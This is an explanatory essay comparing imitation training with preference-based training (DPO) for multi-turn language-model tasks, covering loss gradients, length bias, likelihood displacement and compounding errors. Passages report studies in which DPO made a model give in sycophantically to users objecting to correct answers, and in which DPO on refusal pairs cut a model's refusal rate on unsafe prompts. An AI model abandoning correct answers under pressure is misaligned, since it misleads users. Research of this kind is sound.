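# Whether preference-based training generalises better than imitation on multi-turn tasks

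## Imitation, preference pairs and what counts as generalising

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first pretrain it on trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, adjusting it to predict each next token. The pretrained model continues documents, but it isn't yet an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that predicting web text and doing what a user asks are different objectives.

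Post-training can use example responses in two main ways. Imitation training raises the probability of each token in a given good response. Preference-based training compares responses to the same prompt and trains the model to favour the better one. The hypothesis is that comparisons teach the rule behind a good response, while imitation teaches only what good responses sound like. If so, the difference should matter most in multi-turn tasks, where the model responds several times and each response changes what comes next.

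In practice developers use the two in sequence, so a "preference-trained" model has nearly always been trained by imitation first. To turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired labellers to write responses and trained the model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. They then collected the labellers' rankings of model outputs on 33,000 prompts and trained on those. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents every stage of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the same order. Its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was pretrained, then given a shorter "midtraining" on selected maths, code and question-answering text. It was then trained by imitation on about 2.3 million examples, then on 200,000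 preference pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning.

### The two losses

A loss is the number that training pushes down. Imitation training, which the literature calls supervised fine-tuning (SFT), needs a prompt $x$ and a good response $y_c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_{c,t}\mid x,\,y_{c,<t}\right)\right]$$

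$\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\cdot)$ is the probability that the model with those weights gives to what is left of the bar, given what is right of it. The good response has $T$ tokens; $y_{c,t}$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{c,<t}$ is all the tokens before it. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. This is the pretraining loss on different text, except that it covers the assistant's words and skips the user's, as a textbook page from the publisher Manning describes. Every token in the response has the same weight in the sum, whether it helps state the decision or is part of a pleasantry, and the formula includes no wrong response for comparison.

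Direct preference optimization (DPO) brings the wrong response in. It trains on preference pairs, each made of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ to one prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_c)-h_\theta(y_r)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

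The probability of a whole response, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before DPO begins, so $h_\theta(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more or less likely a response is under the current model than under the reference. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers choose $\beta$, a positive number that controls how far the model may move from the reference. With a small $\beta$, the model has to move further to reduce the loss by the same amount.

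At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so $h_\theta$ is zero for both responses and every pair has a loss of $-\log\sigma(0)$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1. Leaving the chosen response's probability unchanged and cutting the rejected one's to a quarter gives the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two values of $h_\theta$. Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that both probabilities often fall in practice, with the rejected one falling further.

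In a conversation, $x$ is everything before the response being scored. In their basic form, both losses therefore score one response at a time, and neither depends on what comes after it.

Two methods related to DPO use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses during training and a score for each one makes similar responses more or less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted scores without moving far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this same objective, but DPO needs no separate reward model and doesn't generate new responses during training. In reinforcement learning from a checkable reward, a program scores the responses. For mathematics, the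 Olmo 3 checker compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0, and for code it runs test cases. This is not preference-based training, because nobody compares two responses, but like RLHF it uses on-policy data, meaning responses written by the model being trained. DPO can also use on-policy data, but its pairs are often off-policy, meaning that other models or people wrote them.

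### Asking which margin

Suppose a user shares a company's accounts and asks for "the margin", but the accounts list both a gross margin of 41% and an operating margin of 12%. A good response asks which one the user means, while a bad one guesses and answers 12%. Imitation training would use only the good response. DPO would use both, with the good response as the chosen one and the guess as the rejected one.

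A trained model could ask a clarifying question for two reasons. It may have learned a procedure, meaning a rule for what to do in a situation, such as asking when the question fits more than one entry in the table. Or it may have learned surface form, meaning the wording, length, format and topic that accompany good responses in the training data without producing them. In that case, it could just have become more likely to write "Could you clarify" when given a financial table. If every training prompt is ambiguous, the procedure and the surface form predict the same words, so a low loss doesn't show which one the model learned.

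Including a bad response in each pair does not guarantee that the model learns the intended behaviour. If every chosen response asks and every rejected one answers, a model can satisfy DPO by always asking. Sebastian Raschka's *dpo vs supervised finetuning* warns that repeated preferences for certain phrases or long answers can influence a model more than developers intend. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows that pairs differing only in surface form can strongly reinforce that form. Its experiment used a small Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Imitating responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with the model making almost every word a heading.

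Cases like the margin question also occur in real experiments. In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations about financial tables in which the assistant must either ask a clarifying question or answer. In one conversation, the user wanted a firm's total liabilities for 2018 but didn't specify the year, and the table listed figures for both 2019 and 2018. The imitation-trained version gave the 2019 figure, while the version trained with their own method, an extension of DPO, asked which year the user meant.

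To find out what a model has learned, researchers need an out-of-distribution test, which uses situations that differ in a stated way from those in training. The mildest change is a new topic, such as a hospital's table with two counts of beds. A test can also change the wording, for example by dropping the word "margin" or the question mark. Longer conversations give early mistakes room to compound. They can introduce the ambiguity in the eighth turn, or settle it in the second and check that the model still goes by the answer much later. Changing the rule is a more demanding test. If the firm that runs the assistant instructs it to read "margin" as operating margin, the model should no longer ask, even though the table still has two entries. A model that had truly learned to ask when a question is ambiguous might fail this test by applying its rule too rigidly, so a failure here is weaker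 evidence against a learned procedure than a failure on new topics.

The most telling cases are those where the right action is the opposite one. If the table holds a single margin, or the user has already mentioned operating profit, the model should just answer. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) gives two examples from PACIFIC, the collection of financial conversations that Chen and colleagues also used. "How about 2018?" looks vague, but earlier turns show that the user still means the net carrying amount of long-term debt, so the assistant should answer. "What was the Net carrying amount of long-term debt?" looks complete, but the table gives that amount for two years, so the assistant should ask. A model that had learned to ask whenever a question is short and vague would get both wrong.

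Testing on opposite cases also requires a suitable score, because accuracy can be high even if a model always takes the same action. On a reading-comprehension dataset where one of the two actions, asking or answering, is much more common, one of the DPO baselines that Chen and colleagues tested chose correctly 88.0% of the time, but its macro F1 was 46.8. F1 combines how often a model is right when it takes an action with how often it takes that action when it should. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for asking and answering with equal weight. A model that always took the more common action, and was right 88% of the time, would also score 46.8.

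### What comparisons change at once

Studies that set imitation against preference-based training often vary four things together:

- whether the model gets bad responses at all, or only good ones;
- who wrote the responses: people, other models, or the model in training;
- whether training scores the outcome of the whole conversation or only the next response;
- how much data and how much earlier training each method gets.

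Chen and colleagues added the first three one at a time, using only 50 training conversations. The good responses in their preference pairs were the same ones they used for imitation.

| Training | Choice of action (macro F1) | Answer at the end of the exchange (F1) | Answer after a clarifying question (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| Pairs, with bad responses by another model | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
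| Plus the model's own responses | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Plus simulated outcomes of the conversation | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

The first and last rows show preference-based training 13 points ahead on the choice of action, but the bad responses account for fewer than six of those points. On the two measures that follow the conversation to its end, preference pairs alone did slightly worse than imitation, and the gain after a clarifying question came entirely from on-policy responses and simulated outcomes. With so little training data, I would not rely on differences of two or three points, but the pattern is reason not to attribute the whole gap to preferences.

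Who wrote the responses can also bias a comparison towards imitation. In the same 50-conversation setting, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary DPO baseline on pairs in which a larger Gemini model wrote the chosen response and a smaller one wrote the rejected response. It reached a macro F1 of 59.4, well below imitation's 69.0, but imitation trained on the dataset's own responses, and the Gemini pairs were not deliberately built to contrast asking with answering. Authorship also matters when comparing preference datasets. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a small Qwen model gained an average of 3.18 points over seven benchmarks from a mixed preference dataset. It gained an average of 0.55 points from five datasets in which one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one.

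The gap between two methods can also depend on the amount of data and the model's earlier training. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, their full method led imitation by 13 points with 50 conversations. With 250, imitation rose to 86.9 and the full method to 89.6, a lead of less than three points. Their starting model, Zephyr, had already been trained with DPO on general chat data. When they started from Mistral 7B, the model Zephyr was built on, imitation on the same 50 conversations reached only 57.7.

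### The matched comparison

The cleanest design is a matched comparison, in which imitation trains on exactly the chosen responses that the preference method also gets, and both methods start from the same model checkpoint. The methods then differ only in the rejected responses and the loss that uses them. Rafailov and colleagues included a baseline of this kind for summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, while further imitation of the chosen summaries brought no significant improvement over the starting model.

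In a larger example, Ettinger and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoint that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following. Training it to imitate responses from the much stronger Qwen3 32B lowered its score on every benchmark and brought the average down to 64.5. DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B, raised the average to 72.9. However, DPO lowered the score on a test of following precise instructions from 79.7 to 75.2, slightly below the imitation run's score.

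This result does not establish that models learn less from imitation in general. The checkpoint had already learned a great deal by imitation, and Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the new responses were weaker than the ones it had trained on before. A response that is no longer worth copying can still be useful as the better half of a preference pair. A matched comparison with such responses shows that contrast adds something after further imitation has stopped helping. It leaves open how the two methods compare when the demonstrations are new and good.

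Swapping the labels is a useful further control because it keeps the training text the same and changes only which response counts as better. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used it to study a two-turn behaviour in which the model answers a factual question correctly, then gives in when the user objects. The DPO stage of Olmo 3 raised the rate of giving in from 12% to 32%. Imitating the chosen responses produced less than half of that rise. DPO on only the pairs where Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one led to a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels on those pairs led to 0.6%. Only 4% of the full dataset was multi-turn conversations, and Blank and colleagues found no example in it of a model giving in to a mistaken user. The contrast between the two models'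 responses had unintentionally changed how the trained model behaved in a second turn.

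## What a pair of good and bad responses teaches

Two responses to the same prompt are usually similar. If a good and a bad one share their topic, tone and length and differ only in what the assistant does, training on the difference should teach the model the better action without changing the features they share. This is the theoretical case for preference pairs, and the gradients of the preference and imitation losses show how far it holds.

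### What cancels within a pair

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises it fastest, and training steps the opposite way. A neural network's gradient is too complicated to follow by hand, but that of a log-linear model is not. Such a model describes each response by a list of features, $f(x,y)$, and has one weight in $\theta$ for each feature:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(\theta\cdot f(x,y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(\theta\cdot f(x,y')\right)}$$

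The dot product multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the results. The sum below the line runs over all possible responses $y'$, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Differentiating the logarithm gives

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=f(x,y)-\bar f(x)$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the average of the features over the responses that the model currently gives to the prompt. An imitation step therefore moves the weights along the gap between the good response and the model's own average. A DPO step takes the same expression for the chosen response and subtracts the one for the rejected response. Both contain $\bar f(x)$, so it drops out:

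$$\Delta\theta_{\text{SFT}}\propto f(x,y_c)-\bar f(x),\qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{DPO}}\propto \beta\,w\left[f(x,y_c)-f(x,y_r)\right]$$

The factor $w=\sigma(-\beta[h_\theta(y_c)-h_\theta(y_r)])$ is one half at the start of training and shrinks towards zero as $h_\theta(y_c)$ rises above $h_\theta(y_r)$. Any feature with the same value in both responses cancels out.

Suppose a user asks for "the margin" of a company whose accounts list two margins. The model currently asks a question in 10% of its responses to this prompt, names the company in 30% and writes 40 words on average. The chosen response asks which margin the user means, and the rejected one guesses. Both name the company and are 30 words long.

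| | Asks a question | Names the company | Length in tens of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Chosen response | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rejected response | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Imitation step | +0.9 | +0.7 | −1 |
| DPO step, before scaling by $\beta w$ | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Imitation makes the model more likely to ask, but it also teaches it to name the company and write less, because the good response happens to do both. DPO changes only the weight for asking, because the features that both responses share cancel out. Geng and colleagues saw this in a real model. When both responses in every pair had three bold headings, DPO barely changed the model's average number of headings, from 5.9 to 6.1. They also proved that, for a simple classifier called logistic regression, training a student to prefer a weak teacher's labels to those of an even weaker teacher improves the student with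 high probability, even when either teacher's labels alone could mislead it.

Cancellation can also remove useful training signal. If the model often misreads tables but both responses in the pair copy the figures correctly, the imitation step rewards correct copying and the DPO step does not. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, point out that this holds beyond log-linear models, because adding the same amount to the reward of both responses leaves DPO's loss unchanged. Such pairs can teach a model when to use a skill, but the model has to learn the skill itself elsewhere.

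In a neural network, text that the two responses share cancels only in part. Lambert derives the DPO gradient for the general case, which has the same form but with the gradients of the two log-probabilities in place of the features. Each token's gradient depends on the tokens before it, so a sentence that appears in both responses after different openings contributes a different gradient in each.

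### When the better response is also longer

If the chosen response runs to 50 words because it explains why it is asking, and the guess stays at 30, the DPO step becomes +1 for asking, 0 for the company and +2 for length, measured in tens of words. A 30-word clarifying question scores 7 along this direction (1 for asking and 6 for length), while a 50-word guess scores 10, all from length. The step therefore favours the padded guess over the short question.

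That result depends on the units. If length were measured in hundreds of words, its part of the step would be 0.2, and the short question would score 1.06 and the padded guess 0.1. Nobody chooses such units for a neural network, where the share of each step that goes to length depends on how strongly length affects the network's gradients. That is hard to know in advance.

Preference data favour length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred responses were on average about 5% longer than the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and about 8% longer in a set of Reddit summaries. But a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as either kind. The log-linear model can explain the overshoot. An imitation step reaches zero once the model's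 average length matches that of the good responses, whereas a DPO step shrinks only as $w$ does, because the difference between the two responses is fixed. The model can therefore move far past anything in the data before training stops. A smaller $\beta$ makes $w$ shrink more slowly, and Park and colleagues found longer answers with smaller $\beta$.

Ferrara and colleagues measured the effect on MultiPref, a public dataset with judgments from 227 annotators. They first trained each model by imitation on the responses that most annotators had preferred, then ran DPO on the comparisons. DPO lengthened a 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 96 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model's by 68. In another experiment, they ended every response with a signature and simulated annotators who, on average, favoured women's names. The smaller model signed with women's and men's names about equally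 often before DPO, but afterwards the probability of a woman's name was 0.96.

One result from MultiPref fits the theory less well. The annotators favoured Markdown formatting and length about equally, but DPO raised the share of formatted answers by less than the measurement uncertainty. The gradient comparison shows which features training can change, but it is a poor guide to how much each one will change in a real network.

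Pairs made from two fixed models, a larger one for every chosen response and a smaller one for every rejected response, can carry many such differences at once. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives a formula for how often a single surface feature is enough to pick out the chosen response:

$$\text{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left|p_c-p_r\right|$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the larger model's responses that have the feature and $p_r$ is the share of the smaller model's. If the larger model uses bullet points 70% of the time and the smaller one 20%, a rule based only on bullet points is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower that figure. A feature that looks harmless overall can still be informative within one subject, for instance if the larger model uses more hash signs in mathematics and fewer in code.

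The chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B, compared with 55% of pairs in a dataset that drew on many models and took its labels from a judge model. Two OLMo 2 models produced pairs with almost no length bias, yet a classifier that saw only formatting marks in their answers to school mathematics problems still ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, the classifier was right every time. DPO on fixed pairs also taught models to separate chosen from rejected responses much more reliably than DPO on the mixed dataset did, but improved their benchmark scores far less. One would expect this if the models had learned the generators' styles, although the study did not vary those styles directly to establish the cause. When the study drew responses from nine models, without a judge, the average gain was larger than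 with the usual fixed pair for three of the four models it trained.

Developers have tried to stop length from distinguishing good responses from bad ones. Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length between the two responses to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning. This limits the bias but doesn't remove it, since a dataset in which every chosen response is 90 tokens longer would pass. Park and colleagues changed the loss so that a pair counts for less when its chosen response is the longer one. On their own data, this brought response lengths close to those of the imitation-trained model. On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues found that a mild version of this change removed most of the added length but left the model preferring the shorter response in pairs where the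 lengths differed widely. At the strength Park and colleagues had published, answers from the smaller model fell to 138 tokens, but the share with Markdown rose to 70%, above the 62% from ordinary DPO.

### When both responses become less likely

Lambert noted that during DPO the chosen response often loses probability along with the rejected one. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and both responses start with a log-probability of −50, which gives a loss of 0.693. After some training, the chosen response has fallen to −55 and the rejected one to −70. The margin $h_\theta$ is then $-5-(-20)=15$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.5)$, about 0.201. The loss has fallen by more than two thirds, even though the chosen response has become about 150 times less likely.

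Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability during preference training. The lost probability moves to other responses, which may be harmless variants of the chosen one or much worse.

In a log-linear model, displacement can begin with the first step. A response's probability rises or falls depending on whether it scores above or below the model's average response along the DPO direction. Suppose a response gets one point for asking a question and two for every ten words. The chosen response, a 50-word clarifying question, scores 11 against an average of 8.1, so it gains probability. If the model usually wrote 60 words instead of 40, the average would be 12.1, and the clarifying question would lose probability to even longer replies.

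*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, instead attributes the rejected response's faster fall to a steeper gradient with respect to its log-probability. But the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so its slopes with respect to them are equal and opposite. The slopes do differ with respect to the probabilities themselves, and the steeper one belongs to the less likely response.

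Razin and colleagues produced displacement with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They again explain this by cancellation. The model has a vector for each word, and a word gains probability to the extent that its vector aligns with the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Whatever the two vectors share drops out of that difference. In the margin example, this kept an irrelevant habit out of the training signal, but here it presumably removed the negation, which was the part of the meaning that mattered.

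For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the network's internal vectors. If $H_c$ is the sum of these vectors over the tokens of the chosen response and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected response, the score is

$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model's internal vectors for the two responses are more similar. The researchers sorted the pairs in a public preference dataset by this score and trained on 512 pairs at a time. The chosen responses lost more probability when the score was higher. Edit distance, which measures how much text must change to turn one response into the other, did not predict these losses. So pairs that differ only in the action need not cause displacement, even if they share most of their wording, as long as the model's internal vectors for them are different enough.

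Their most worrying result came from safety training. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt and always ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. DPO on these pairs still cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. A pair of refusals doesn't train the model to prefer refusing over answering, so it does nothing to keep the model refusing.

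The usual remedy adds the imitation loss on the chosen response, multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, to the DPO loss. In the numerical example, the fall from −50 to −55 adds $5\lambda$ to the total. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 that is 0.5, slightly more than the 0.49 reduction from the wider margin, so widening the margin this way no longer lowers the total loss. The model can still reach the same margin by keeping the chosen response at −50 and lowering the rejected one to −65. The added term also trains the model on everything else in the chosen response, including the company's name and the incidental length, which the contrast had cancelled. In the refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate further.

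### A lower loss and a better model

Because of displacement, a falling DPO loss is weak evidence that responses are improving. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) judges training objectives by win rate, the probability that an evaluator prefers the model's response to one from a fixed competitor, such as the model before training. It tests whether any improvement in an objective raises the win rate, and whether the best possible value of the objective comes with the highest possible win rate.

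Training directly for win rate has both properties by definition. RLHF optimises a form of win rate, so it also has both, except for the effect of the penalty that keeps the model close to its reference model. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so it has the second property with the same exception, but it lacks the first. Training a model to imitate preferred responses has neither property.

One of their counterexamples for DPO also applies to the margin question. Suppose a model asks a question 60% of the time and guesses 40% of the time. After training, it asks 9% of the time, guesses 1% of the time and otherwise gives a useless reply that loses every comparison. The odds of asking rather than guessing have risen from 1.5 to 9, so the DPO loss on pairs of questions and guesses has fallen. But the trained model loses at least nine in ten comparisons with the original. On-policy data would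 expose the useless replies but would not restore the first property. In another example, where the current model generates fresh responses throughout, a model that gives the best response 80% of the time has a higher DPO loss than one that gives it 10% of the time.

For imitation, Zhang and Ranganath derived an exact limit. It applies when the starting model writes both responses to each prompt and training then imitates the preferred one perfectly:

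$$\text{win rate}=\tfrac12+2\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\operatorname{Var}_{y}\,q(x,y)\right]$$

$q(x,y)$ is the average probability that response $y$ beats another response from the starting model, and the variance is over the starting model's responses. If all of them are equally good, the variance is zero and imitation gains nothing. Suppose the starting model asks a clarifying question 10% of the time and guesses otherwise, asking always beats guessing, and two responses of the same kind are equally likely to win. The winner of a pair is then a clarifying question whenever at least one of the two responses asks, which happens with probability $1-0.9^2$, or 19%. Perfect imitation of the winners therefore raises the rate of asking only from 10% to 19%, and the win rate over the starting model to 54.5%. A model that always asked would win 95% of the time. DPO on the same pairs isn't limited to this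 gain, because its loss keeps falling as the odds of asking rise.

The limit doesn't necessarily apply to good demonstrations from other sources. If a person writes responses that all ask a question, a model that imitated them perfectly would ask one every time. DPO's theoretical advantage is therefore clearest when the only good responses available are the better ones from the model itself.

In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, ease of training mattered more than these guarantees. They started with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and used the same automatic judge for the training labels and the final test. Imitation and DPO with a large $\beta$ performed about as well as the theory predicted. RLHF fell well short of its prediction, even with direct access to the judge. On dialogue data, variants that optimised win rate directly had win rates between 34% and 70% against the starting model,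 so some were worse than the model they started from.

### What the contrast should teach

The theory predicts that preference pairs teach a model whatever differs between the two responses, whether that is the procedure or its surface form. Annotators' labels can't be used to determine whether the procedure or the form matters. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if annotators all favour some attribute, their choices look the same whether the attribute makes responses better or the annotators merely share a bias towards it, so whoever constructs the data has to build that distinction into it.

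A procedure also includes a condition for when to apply it, which one pair can't show. To represent the condition, we can add a feature to the log-linear model that equals 1 only if the response asks a question and the prompt is ambiguous. In the original pair, the chosen and rejected responses differ by one on both this feature and the feature for asking, so DPO raises both weights together and the model learns in part to ask even when the prompt is clear. We can then add a second pair with a clear prompt, where the chosen response answers and the rejected one asks. As before, the model starts out asking 10% of the time on every prompt.

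| | Asks | Asks when the prompt is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ambiguous prompt | +1 | +1 |
| DPO, clear prompt | −1 | 0 |
| DPO, both pairs | 0 | +1 |
| Imitation, ambiguous prompt | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Imitation, clear prompt | −0.1 | 0 |
| Imitation, both responses | +0.8 | +0.9 |

With both pairs, the first DPO step teaches the model only the conditional rule. Imitating the two chosen responses initially teaches it to ask more often in general. Further imitation corrects this, because the training signal against asking on clear prompts grows as the model starts to ask there. In this simplified setting, both methods teach the rule given enough varied examples. DPO does so more directly, which should matter most when training is short or examples are few.

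In a conversation, the condition that determines which response is better may appear several turns back. For example, two users might both end by asking for "the margin", but only one has already said which margin they mean. If the training pairs don't include both kinds of conversation, the last message alone predicts which response is better, and DPO does no more than imitation to teach the model to use the earlier turn.

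## How mistakes build up over a conversation

Imitation data and preference data both usually come from conversations the model took no part in. The model learns to respond when a careful person or another model wrote every earlier reply, but in use it wrote those replies itself. If it guesses what "the margin" means in its second turn, it may face a confused user in its third, in a conversation that no careful demonstrator would have produced. Statisticians call this change in inputs between training and use covariate shift. It is the main theoretical reason to expect imitation to do badly over many turns, and most of the theory comes from research on robots, driving and games.

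### From one error to many

Suppose that in each turn the model has a 2% chance of making a mistake, meaning something the demonstrators would not have done, and that it never recovers. About 18% of conversations ($1-0.98^{10}$) would then contain a mistake after ten turns, and 33% after twenty. The average number of affected turns grows faster, from 1.0 in a ten-turn conversation to 3.7 in a twenty-turn one, because a mistake also affects every later turn. If the model always recovered by the next turn, the averages would be only 0.2 and 0.4.

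Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Suppose a learner imitates an expert over a conversation of $T$ turns, and each turn has a loss between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which the learner departs from the expert on histories that the expert produced. The learner can make an error on any of the $T$ turns, and each error can add at most $T$ to the total loss, so the learner's expected total loss can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$. With ten turns and a 2% error rate, the extra loss is at most 2, the equivalent of two completely failed turns. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, but it is a worst case, and an ordinary chat offers many chances to recover.

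Ross and colleagues also found a way to make the growth linear. In their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the learner first imitates expert demonstrations and then acts for itself. The expert states what the right action would have been in each situation the learner reached. The learner retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. The bound becomes

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

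where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own histories, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the user objects to a wrong margin and an expert could put it right in the next turn, $u$ is about 1 and the ten-turn loss is at most 0.2. If the assistant has already emailed the wrong figure to an investor, later turns may not be able to repair the damage. In the worst case $u$ is as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

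DAgger uses only imitation, with no comparisons between responses. The argument that mistakes compound therefore counts against training only on other people's histories, whatever the loss. It applies to ordinary imitation because demonstrations include the demonstrator's history.

### When imitation avoids the growth

Even without an expert on hand to correct the learner, quadratic growth is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how small the error over a whole trajectory becomes when training minimises the log loss, which is the imitation loss that language models use. For an expert who always responds to the same history in the same way, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

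$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is expected total reward instead of cost, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, and $n$ is the number of demonstrated trajectories. $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training chooses among. The number of turns does not appear in the formula.

The proof works because the log loss, summed over all turns, fits the model to whole conversations. The learner and the expert hold the same conversation until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is speaking. A learner that closely fits the expert's conversations therefore also stays close to the expert in its own. The earlier calculation kept the error rate at 2% per turn however long the conversation was. This guarantee instead limits the chance of an error anywhere in the conversation,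 which was 18% in that calculation. If conversations were twice as long, the same limit would allow an error rate of only about 1% per turn.

Language models meet some of the conditions better than others. They use the same weights in every turn, as the result requires. With separate weights for each turn, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with the number of turns. The total reward must also have a fixed maximum, as it can when the whole conversation gets a single grade. If every turn earns its own reward, $R$ rises with the number of turns and the loss grows linearly, as it does with DAgger.

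The learner must also be able to represent the expert's policy. If it can't, and this causes a fixed error rate per turn, the length of the conversation again multiplies that error. Human demonstrators don't meet the remaining condition, because they vary their responses. The loss then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and if every turn earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the conversation's length. Foster and colleagues proved that querying the expert during training does not, in general, remove this growth.

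In experiments by Foster and colleagues, task length made little difference when a simulated figure learned to walk or a model learned an Atari game. It did matter in the language task, where the model had to close nested brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert's rule needing a more complex network to represent it as the sequences get longer. Long conversations may be more like the bracket task than the walking task, since a late answer can depend on any earlier question that is still unresolved.

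Access to the expert also helps in some constructed tasks for reasons unrelated to length. In one two-step task, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but correcting a wrong first action is simple. A learner that has only demonstrations must master the complicated rule, while one that can ask the expert about its own mistakes needs to learn only the correction.

### Copying the wrong cue

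A model can also match demonstrations closely by following a rule that works only while the expert chooses the actions. Suppose a driver switches between braking and not braking once every fifty video frames. A model that repeats the previous frame's action matches the driver 98% of the time. But when the model drives, it repeats its own actions, so if it starts without braking, it never brakes. It departs from the expert on almost every trip, so the guarantee for whole trajectories doesn't help.

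de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the light can learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the demonstrations well and fails on the road. A model that cannot see the dashboard has to attend to the pedestrian instead. They reproduced the effect in several control tasks and video games by showing the learner its previous action. In Pong, this extra information improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but lowered the score in play.

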